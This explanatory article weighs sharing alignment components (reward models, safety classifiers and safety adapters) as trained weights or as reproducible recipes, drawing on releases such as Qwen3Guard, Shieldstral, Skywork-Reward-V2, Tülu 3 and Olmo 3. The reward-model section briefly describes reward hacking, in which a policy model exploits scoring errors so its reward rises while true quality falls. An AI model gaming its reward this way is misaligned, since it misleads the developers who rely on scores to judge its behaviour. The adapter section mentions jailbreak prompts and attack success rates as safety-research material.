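# Sharing Alignment Components as Trained Artifacts or as Reproducible Recipes

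## Reward models, safety classifiers and safety adapters, and the ways to share them

An alignment component is a separately trained part that shapes or checks another model's behaviour. Developers who build assistants on large language models usually train such components as well as the assistant. The main examples are reward models, which score draft answers; safety classifiers, which flag dangerous requests; and safety adapters, which make the assistant more likely to refuse those requests.

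A team that has trained such a component can share it by publishing the trained artifact, meaning the finished weights, or the recipe, meaning the data, code, settings and written instructions someone else would need to train it again. It can also publish both, or keep both private and let outsiders send queries to its servers. Weights suit a developer with one graphics card and a deadline, but a developer who works from a different base model (the pretrained model underneath an assistant) may find them useless and need the recipe. How useful each option is depends largely on how the component connects to the model it serves.

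### Reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better responses. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with a judgement, from a person or another model, of which is better. To get from judgements to scores they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

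$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. For this difference of 1.5, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, so a judge should pick A roughly 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the judge's actual choice. That loss is 0.20 if the judge picked A and 1.70 if the judge picked B, so surprising judgements count for much more. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. He also calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

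The main use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the policy model, which is the language model in training, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y)\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

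The first is the average score of responses $y$ that the policy model $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model before this stage began. The setting $\beta$ controls the weight of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy model is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the penalty for that response is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a score of 2.0 to 1.7. The penalty is needed because a reward model makes mistakes, and a policy model that maximises the score alone may exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This is usually called reward hacking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes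 an experiment in which the score from the reward model used in training goes up while the score from a more reliable one goes down.

A reward model can also be used without further training or changes to any model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the policy model writes N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. If four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, in which developers select responses the same way and then fine-tune the policy model on them.

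Doubling every score from a reward model does not change the result of best-of-N, because the ranking stays the same, but in RLHF it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Someone who downloads a reward model for reinforcement learning therefore needs to know the $\beta$ that went with it and how its makers normalised the scores. Neither is in the weights, so the team needs to publish both separately.

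In practice, developers fit a reward model to the responses of one policy model, although it can in principle score any text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, in which the instruction-tuned model that will later go through RLHF generates both responses in every preference pair. The reward model starts as a copy of that model, with a small added layer that turns its internal state into a score. Its training therefore covers the answers that one policy model tends to produce, including their typical length, layout and mistakes. Another policy model may produce kinds of responses that the preference data didn't include. Even if the reward model ranks them correctly, its scores may be too close together to teach the other model much.

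### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as acceptable or not, often with the category of harm. Developers place it before the assistant, after it, or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, is designed to go before the assistant. It reads the user's prompt and returns a verdict, the most likely category of harm and a confidence score. The application then blocks the request, lets it through, logs it or sends it for review. Averaged over seven public benchmarks, the smaller of its two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

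*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) instead classifies responses. A response classifier has to judge what the assistant did with the request as well as the request itself, because a harmful prompt often draws a refusal or a harmless answer. In the first training phase, more than half of the 478,532 responses came from the pool of harmful prompts, yet only 30.2% of all the responses were unsafe.

In either position, the classifier needs only text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested four public guard models from different model families, and all four worked from raw text, without access to the internal activations of the model under study. A developer can therefore put a downloaded classifier around almost any assistant, including one that runs on another company's servers and whose weights are not public. The developer can also update the classifier without changing the assistant.

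A safety classifier depends on a content policy, the written rules for which content it should flag. Most guard models learn a fixed set of categories during training, so a product with different rules needs a retrained classifier. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that avoids this retraining by taking three inputs: an instruction that sets context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and the text or image to judge. Shieldstral compares its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two larger, text-only classifiers that also label content under a policy the user supplies.

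Unlike a reward model, a safety classifier needs a fixed score threshold above which the application acts. If that threshold is badly placed, the classifier will block too much or too little, however well it ranks the content. A release is therefore incomplete without its thresholds. HaloGuard 1.0 has a separate threshold for each label, calibrated on held-out data, and its server loads them from a small file when it runs.

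### Safety adapters

A safety adapter is a small set of added weights, or a change to a model's activations, that makes an otherwise unchanged model behave more safely. The commonest form uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

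If $W$ is $d_{\mathrm{out}} \times d_{\mathrm{in}}$, then $B$ is $d_{\mathrm{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\mathrm{in}}$. The rank $r$ is much smaller than either dimension of $W$, as *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) specifies. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and a rank of 16, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, under 1% as many. The adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is easy to send.

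In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters of this kind on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), each paired with a safe reply. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the adapter cut the attack success rate in one jailbreak test from 40.05% to 7.80%, while the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 71.2 to 70.2. When they trained all the model's weights on the same data, attacks almost never succeeded, but the mathematics score fell to 60.4.

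Developers can also vary an adapter's strength from prompt to prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) adds a safety adapter to two matrices in the model's attention layers and multiplies the adapter's contribution by a number called a gate. To compute the gate, the system first runs the prompt with the adapter off. The gate is large for risky prompts and small for ordinary ones, so replies to ordinary prompts stay close to the original model's.

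A steering vector dispenses with matrices. As a language model processes text, it carries a running list of numbers from layer to layer, the residual stream. A developer feeds the model pairs of contrasting prompts, records these numbers at one layer $\ell$, and takes the average difference between the two sides. The result is a vector $v$, and during generation the developer adds a multiple of it back at the same layer:

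$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces this averaging method to a simpler version that used a single pair of prompts. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a positive value brings out the target behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. For a safety adapter, the target behaviour might be refusal.

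Both forms attach to the internals of a particular model. The product $BA$ is a correction to one matrix $W$, and $v$ is a direction among the activations of one layer. Neither can be added to a model whose layers have a different width. If the widths match but the models were trained differently, the addition is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether it still does anything useful. Even *SafeGene* (2026), which presents adapters designed for reuse, assumes compatible architectures and places of insertion. The user also needs control of the served model's weights or activations, which a hosted assistant does not normally give. Best-of-N selection and classification do not require this control because they work on finished text.

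### What a team can release

A component comes with several items that a team can publish or withhold separately, so "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe the choice. The items differ by component.

| Item | Reward model | Safety classifier | Safety adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Scores for responses that users submit | Labels or risk scores for text that users submit | Replies from the whole adapted model, since the adapter does nothing alone |
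| Weights | A language model with a scoring layer | A language model or smaller text classifier, with thresholds | $B$ and $A$ for each adapted matrix, or a vector |
| Data | Pairs of responses with judgements | Labelled prompts and responses | Harmful prompts with safe replies, or contrasting prompts |
| Training code and settings | Starting checkpoint, loss, score normalisation | Starting checkpoint, weighting of categories, calibration | Rank, choice of layers, multiplier or gate |
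| Annotator instructions | How to compare two responses | How to label borderline cases | How to write or choose a safe reply |
| Content policy or constitution | Principles for the judge, where a model does the judging | Rules on what to flag | Rules on which requests to refuse |

Mistral offered the Shieldstral weights for download under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification, and described the training data in prose. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the recipe instead. It draws about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and uses scripts to rebuild the collection from the original sources, so the team never redistributes anyone else's data. It also separates the 75,112 training rows whose licences permit commercial use from the 22,332 whose licences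 restrict it. But the labels come from Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, and nobody could repeat the labelling step if Meta had not published its weights. A recipe for one component can therefore depend on another developer's trained artifact.

Annotator instructions are easy to overlook, but two teams with identical prompts and category names could still label borderline cases differently and so train different classifiers. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their classifiers confused violent and nonviolent crime in both directions. They concluded that the distinction was real and that the annotation guidance needed to define it more clearly.

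Some recipes generate training data from a written policy. HaloGuard 1.0 starts from what its developers call a constitution, which has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. Language models use it to generate the training prompts, including harmless counterparts for each harmful subcategory that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent. The resulting dataset has 1,259,451 records. The method follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the HaloGuard 1.0 report describes as a closed system around a frontier model, with no released weights. Outsiders can reach that system only through the assistant it guards, so they have even less access than with the hosted option in the table, which lets users query the component directly.

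Some teams publish nearly everything. The release for *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) links each experimental condition to its base model, adapter or checkpoint, training data list, recipe record, random seeds and evaluation outputs. With a release like this, outsiders can run the adapter as is or work from the recipe that produced it.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades releases of whole models by sorting 17 items into three cumulative classes. The lowest class requires the weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds training and evaluation code and evaluation data, and the top class adds training datasets, preprocessing code and intermediate checkpoints. According to the framework, a release in the lowest class is enough to study and modify a model but not to reproduce it fully. The framework also works well for alignment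 components, except that it has no separate entry for annotator instructions or a content policy, which define what a reward model or classifier is supposed to measure.

### What "reproducible" can mean

Teams that publish recipes often call the result reproducible, and teams that publish weights sometimes do too. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found eight distinct concerns under that term. These include whether a different team can get the same results from the original code and data, whether it can get them with its own code or data, and whether a labelling process gives the same labels over time. Conference rules are just as broad. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lists code and data, detailed instructions, a checkpoint or access to a hosted model as possible routes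 to reproducibility (reprinted in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, 2026). Under the checklist, a new model should come with a way to access or rebuild it. For alignment components, it helps to separate three aims.

One way to check a shared component is to rerun its published evaluation. An outsider runs the same component on the same test data and checks that the results match the reported numbers. This requires no training, but it does require the test data, the scoring code, and either the weights or a hosted version that stays fixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a release roughly like this. The package contains the training prompts and the finished scoring rubrics for two reward-model benchmarks, and the paper names a dated snapshot of GPT-5 rather than a model name that might later point to a different model.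 The package omits the full code for building rubrics and running reinforcement learning, so an outsider with access to the right evaluator model can recompute the benchmark rewards but cannot repeat the training run.

Retraining on the same base model is more demanding. The outsider uses the original base model and the published recipe to try to produce a component that behaves like the original. Requiring identical weights would be too strict, because training involves random choices and, as Raff and colleagues note, many numerical operations give slightly different results on different hardware. The sensible standard is similar behaviour within a stated margin. A single original run doesn't show how much variation to expect, so setting that margin takes several runs. *Shared SFT Lessons*, for example, reports the spread across three random seeds for some of its experiments, which an outsider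 can compare with a new run.

A developer who has moved to another base model wants the recipe to bring the same kind of benefit there. The new component's weights cannot match the old one's and may not even have the same shape, so the developer has to compare the effects of the two components. Mou and colleagues used the same data to train a separate adapter for each of three base models. The recipe worked on all three, but the loss of general knowledge varied with the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success in the same jailbreak test fell from 18.30% to 0.45%. On Mistral 7B it fell from 56.70% to 7.15%, but that model also lost more general knowledge, with its score on a standard test dropping from 56.81 to 53.36.

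Lambert reports that developers have also applied a larger recipe, the one for Tülu 3, to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM. It is a fully open set of data and methods for turning a base model into an assistant. One of its stages uses about a million preference pairs that are on-policy, meaning that they include responses from the model in training. A developer who changes the base model can reuse the procedure for making these pairs, but would have to generate new responses and have them judged again to keep the stage on-policy. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a general trade-off in which a description of a method alone gives weak reproducibility but generalises well, while a complete shared experiment does the reverse. Frozen data and scripts can make retraining on the original base model almost mechanical, but someone with a newer model may still have to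 work out which steps to repeat.

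## The case for sharing trained artifacts

Someone who downloads finished weights doesn't have to repeat the training, so they can run the component the same day without preference data, annotators or a training budget. Supporters of publishing weights also argue that everyone tests the same component, that a fault found by one user can be fixed for all, and that small developers would otherwise ship products with no protection.

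### The early argument for open reward models

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT appeared, urged the large laboratories to release their reward models. Its author said in the comments that the aim was to get them to do "at least" that, and took no firm position on releasing the language models. The reasoning is that a model gets most of its capabilities from pretraining, while alignment training draws them out in ways people prefer. Publishing a reward model would therefore speed up alignment work without adding much to what a dangerous system could do.

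The post groups the benefits under the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system aligned. The alignment researcher Jan Leike had divided this burden into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. A team that can download a reward model avoids the effort and delay of building one. The author also speculated that alignment improves performance, making it a subsidy, because people had rated instruction-tuned models above models 100 times their size. If so, a free reward model gives developers a commercial reason to align their products.

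Some of these benefits require sharing the dataset as well as the weights. ChatGPT sometimes got the syllable count of a haiku wrong, and the post's author suspected that too few poets had rated its verse. The author proposed an open dataset that experts could extend, much as outside programmers contribute to the software library PyTorch. Releasing only the finished weights would not allow this, because nobody can add ratings to them.

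The author also wanted many people to look for ways reward models break while the stakes were still low, and wanted the values that govern AI to be "visible to all". Both aims are easier to meet with weights than with a written description, because an outsider with the weights can score any pair of responses and see which scores higher.

The author thought the main obstacle was companies' fear of losing their competitive edge, but argued that few companies can afford to train leading models, so a rival with a good reward model would still need the computing power and expertise. The author also argued that no single company could collect enough expert ratings in fields such as mathematics and medicine. One commenter worried that people would learn to game an open reward model, which is an argument for restricting access.

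### What three developers released

Three releases from 2025 and 2026 are examples of developers sharing trained artifacts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents safety classifiers in two variants. The Generative variant judges a whole prompt or response, and the Stream variant checks a response token by token, so an application can stop the response midway. On 4 August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier that takes the policy as an input. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models from the company Skywork.

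| | Qwen3Guard | Shieldstral | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in two variants | One model with 3 billion parameters | Eight models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 for four models, Llama community licences for four |
| Training data | 1.19 million samples, described | 54.1 million samples, described | 26 million preference pairs, described |
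| Code | Public repository | Code for running the model | Code for running the models |
| Content policy or instructions | Nine categories and three severity levels, in full | The user writes the policy | Outline of the annotation protocol |

The Qwen team's licence covers the models. The team explains how it made the training samples but gives no link to download them. Language models wrote many of the prompts from keywords for each harm category, a model without safety training wrote unsafe replies, and several Qwen models voted on the labels. The team did publish a test set of reasoning traces and responses that people had labelled.

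Mistral AI's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, provides the classifier's weights, instructions for running it and a list of its limitations, but not its training data. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), describes that data in detail. For each public dataset, Mistral's team wrote a separate procedure that converted the labels to yes-or-no questions and set how strict the classifier should be. An outsider would have to write those procedures again to recreate the training data.

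Skywork's position on sharing data is less clear. It published both models and datasets for its first generation in September 2024. For the second generation, its press release (Skywork, 2025) links to the models, a code repository and the paper, and its repository page does not link to the preference pairs. However, Liu and colleagues describe licence and attribution files for the full set of 40 million pairs, which suggests that Skywork at least prepared it for redistribution.

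The licence can also limit which model a team can use. Skywork recommends its 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 for most uses, and that model averages 85.8 across seven reward-model benchmarks. A company that can accept only Apache 2.0 would instead use the model of the same size built on Qwen3, which averages 79.3.

All three developers built these components for general use with other people's models. Anyone can inspect the preferences in Skywork's reward models, but this provides no information about the reward model behind ChatGPT. The forum post called for making that kind of system visible to the public.

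### What a download saves

Liu and colleagues give unusually full figures for the human work behind a reward model. Fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs and less than $100,000, excluding the cost of computing and labelling by language models. The sum is modest for a company, but few small teams can wait nine months or manage that many annotators.

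Cheaper substitutes for careful human annotation did much worse. Adding preference pairs that language models had filtered without human guidance raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points. In a separate test, annotators who saw just the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4, from 71.0 to 71.4. Annotators who also had search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol for checking answers raised it by 3.2. A team without annotators would struggle to reproduce that last gain from a written recipe, but can benefit from it by using the trained weights.

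The Shieldstral report has similar evidence for classifiers. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. On a validation set built around unfamiliar safety categories, a version trained only on public datasets scored 61.1%. Adding samples that a language model generated to teach fine distinctions between categories raised the score to 84.4%, and averaging the weights of three models raised it to 88.7%. Someone who gathered the same public datasets would still have to generate the other samples and repeat the averaging.

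Other teams have quickly put the published weights to use, without having to train a classifier first. *Shieldstral* appeared in July 2026 and its weights in August. By September, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had included the model in a test of moderation on the social network Bluesky. The researchers gave the classifier Bluesky's full policy and asked ten questions about each post, one for each harm label. *SalamahBench* (2026) used the largest Generative Qwen3Guard in a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, and *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) used the same model to judge the safety of medical AI models.

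The Qwen team also used its classifier as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, and reports that the resulting model became much safer while staying about as helpful. The same downloaded classifier can therefore serve as a filter, a research tool or a training signal.

### One object for everyone to test

Shared weights let a competitor check a developer's numbers. In its model card, Mistral published results for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model on five English prompt benchmarks that the Qwen team had also used. Mistral averaged the scores from the model's strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode, which treats it as safe. The Qwen team's figures, averaged the same way, are within one point of Mistral's on all five. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of user prompts, Mistral's average is 75.6 and the Qwen team's is 75.9.

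Skywork's repository page lets users run a smaller check before relying on a model. It includes two answers to a sum about sharing apples, one right and one wrong, with the expected scores. The recommended model gives the right answer 23.0 and the wrong one 3.59 with one software library, and 23.125 and 3.58 with another. A user whose scores are far from these has probably formatted the text wrongly.

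Sharing trained artifacts also lets researchers study many components side by side. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, released 70 reward-model checkpoints with RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. According to the *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*, Ai2 used them to compare benchmark scores with results in reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. Other researchers can repeat that comparison on the same 70 models, so retraining can't be the cause of any difference in their results.

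A developer that shares a trained model can make a corrected version available to every user, as Skywork did with its first generation of models. After the original release, Skywork removed 4,957 training pairs whose wording overlapped heavily with prompts in RewardBench, the earlier version of Ai2's benchmark, and trained the model on the cleaned data. But finding such an overlap requires the training data, which Skywork had published. For the second generation, a user who has only the weights must rely on the developer's own check. Liu and colleagues report that they removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt.

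Reuse can spread weaknesses as well as corrections. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data, which they took as a sign of stagnation. A blind spot in one popular release may therefore turn up in many products, and agreement between two of these reward models is weak evidence that either is right.

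### ROOST and the case for shared safety tools

The nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which helps companies release safety software and models for general use, supports the argument about small developers. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025), which announced the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST argues that online safety suffers from too little transparency, access and innovation, and that closed systems concentrate risk. A platform dealing with harmful posts can start using a ready-made model at once, whereas a recipe would require it to staff a training project.

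ROOST also values permanence, describing the released model as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A company that offers only hosted access can raise the price, change the model or close the service, and a small platform that depends on it has little say. A platform that has downloaded the weights can keep running the same version for as long as it likes. But nobody can recall a faulty version either. The developer can publish a replacement, but users have to hear about it and install it.

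A released model needs a community to support it. ROOST launched its Model Community together with the OpenAI model so that researchers and practitioners who use open models to protect online spaces could work together. Such a group could spread news of faults and fixes.

Hardware is less of a barrier than it was. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters. Demand is also clear. Skywork counted more than 750,000 downloads of its first-generation models and data in nine months. We can't tell from a download count how many of those users would otherwise have shipped without protection, because some would have paid for a hosted service or trained a simpler classifier.

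### What the case assumes

The argument for sharing weights depends on a component still working in its new setting. A reward model must score another policy model's responses sensibly, and a classifier must handle a new product's rules, users and languages. The Qwen team says that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages account for over 94% of the Generative variant's training samples. Performance in most of the 119 must therefore depend heavily on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned. The condition is hardest to meet for safety adapters, because each attaches to one model's internals.

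The argument also depends on users being able to tell when a component is failing. A reward model or classifier returns a score for any text, even text its training didn't prepare it for, so the failure isn't visible. Published benchmark results help only if the component was tested the way the user will run it. The Qwen team calculated its headline average of 90.0 for its largest Generative model on English prompts by taking the better of the strict and loose mode scores on each benchmark. A product normally has to use one mode, and each mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older rival, PolyGuard-Qwen.

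Users can test a classifier on their own traffic with far less labelling than they would need to train one. If it misses 20 of 200 known harmful prompts, the true miss rate is probably between 6% and 14%, which is precise enough for many decisions. Finding 200 harmful prompts is difficult, though. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, someone would have to read a random sample of about 200,000 to find that many. Teams without annotators gain the most from ready-made weights but are the least able to do this checking.

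## The case for sharing recipes

A developer's published weights stay the same as new base models come out. Supporters of sharing recipes argue that a team can adapt a recipe to the next base model, inspect and correct the data, and see which value judgements the recipe's makers built in. A recipe also remains useful after people stop running the checkpoint it produced.

### Tülu 3 and the argument for open recipes

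In November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The paper *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) argued that the data and recipes for post-training, the training that comes after pretraining, mattered most and were the least transparent part of the process. Ai2's announcement, *Tülu 3* (2024), noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, had open data. The team described its release as "not just an artifact, but a comprehensive suite of data and tools", and also reported methods that had failed so that others could avoid them.

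The recipe starts from 939,344 prompts, 57% of them from public sources and the rest written by language models. To make preference pairs, the team had several models answer the same prompt, including an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3. GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. They then trained the policy model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

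Tülu 3 was released with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and each size has its own preference dataset. Ai2 found that preference data gave better results when it included answers from the model being trained, not just from other models, so the recipe is more useful than the finished weights to a team that changes the base model. RewardBench 2 likewise advises teams to take a reward model's recipe rather than simply its weights.

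### What Olmo 3 contains

Tülu 3 covers only post-training, but Ai2 also publishes the pretraining data and code for its own base models, the Olmo series. Ai2's announcement of the third generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), argues that sharing only the finished model hides the context developers need to modify or extend it. Ai2 therefore released the "model flow", its term for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency. The technical report, also titled *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), links to all of these and to the training code, evaluation code and training logs.

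Olmo 3's two main kinds of assistant are Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL).

| Stage | Released data | Models that wrote or judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter model | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most answers; GPT-4.1 wrote tests for code |
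| Think DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers, Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones |
| Think RL | 104,869 prompts | Programs check maths, code and instruction-following; Qwen3 32B judges chat |
| Instruct SFT | 2.15 million examples | GPT-4.1 replaced older GPT answers; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote tool-use examples |
| Instruct DPO | 259,922 pairs | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B wrote some pairs; GPT-4.1 judged others; GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote some multi-turn pairs |
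| Instruct RL | 171,950 prompts | As for Think RL, with easier maths and code |

The GPT models are closed, while the Qwen, QwQ and DeepSeek models have public weights. Ai2's published pairs will remain usable whatever OpenAI does with GPT-4.1. But a developer who wants new pairs for another base model needs access to GPT-4.1 or a substitute, and a substitute may rate the answers differently.

No person chose between the answers in either DPO dataset. For the Think models, the team needed no judge because it always treated the larger Qwen model's answer as the better one. This works for reasoning, where the larger model is right far more often, but it reveals little about what people value. Ettinger and colleagues present the DPO stage mainly as a way to improve capabilities, whereas earlier work used it to match human preferences. Olmo 3 can be fully open partly because there are no human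 preference judgements to withhold.

### Refitting a recipe

Ai2 has reused its own recipes with some success. In December 2025 it applied the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model to a 32-billion-parameter model, which was the strongest fully open chat model of that size in Ai2's evaluations. Olmo 3's Instruct SFT set also reuses 149,958 mathematics prompts from Tülu 3, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), a post in Lambert's newsletter, mentions that Thinking Machines used the Tülu 3 dataset in its product Tinker.

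But moving from one generation of models to the next took more than rerunning scripts. The same post describes the Instruct recipe as an evolution of Tülu 3's, with nearly all the data and training code updated. Ettinger and colleagues first tried to update the preference data by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. The new data did worse than the older data from OLMo 2. The team suspected the newer models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers barely differed. They got better results by always including answers from weaker models and using the worst answer as the rejected one.

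An experiment with a Think model supports that explanation. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered a development checkpoint's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. When the team instead used DPO to train the model to prefer those answers to ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the score rose to 72.9. Someone updating the recipe needs to know that the contrast between stronger and weaker answers matters, because the obvious update, using the best available models for both, removes it.

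A recipe also requires the user to pay for computing. Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster with 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. An alignment component usually costs far less to train than a whole assistant, but it may also need several attempts because results vary between training runs.

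### Inspecting and correcting the data

Some of the value judgements in Olmo 3 are easy to find because Ettinger and colleagues list their filters. One removes examples whose reasoning reflects "Chinese political values". Another, for chat data, limits the length difference between preferred and rejected answers to 100 tokens, because both GPT judges and the larger-model rule favour long answers. A user who disagrees with either choice can change it and retrain. A user with only the weights might notice the resulting behaviour but would not know whether it was deliberate.

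Open data also let outsiders look for problems the original developers missed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of human preferences for signs of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset from 2022, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a Meta dataset.

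Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers attribute such differences partly to who the annotators were and what instructions they received. They recommend checking how a dataset treats different kinds of claims and reweighting it before training. These figures describe the data and don't measure how much less sycophantic a reward model would become after reweighting. Still, a team with only the reward model's weights could measure its sycophancy but not trace it to particular pairs.

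### The missing human judgements

The human preference data in a recipe is rarely public. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. His slides for *Lecture 8* make the weaker claim that "very few" open models do. Both name NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the leading examples of open human preference data.

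The first version, *HelpSteer* (2023), has 37,120 samples that about 200 annotators in the United States rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much broader, with 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Its more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. The CC-BY-4.0 licence allows commercial use.

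Each sample has responses from two of 17 models. Three to five annotators independently scored the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and briefly explained their choice. The team averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result to a whole number. If four annotators gave 2, 2, 1 and −3, for example, the team would drop the −3 and round the average of the others, 1.67, to 2. It removed samples where the closest three scores differed by more than two points. Reward models trained on the resulting data reached 82.4% on the benchmark RM-Bench, about 10 points above the previous best.

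Wang and colleagues also published the annotator guidelines. Annotators had to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, whatever the user's purpose, as in the guidelines' example of a novelist who asks how a character could make a bomb. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes similar exclusions of unsafe content. A reward model can therefore learn little from HelpSteer3 about when to refuse a dangerous request, which a user of the data might not expect. A team that cares about this needs other data. On the remaining requests, annotators were to count an unwarranted refusal as a fault.

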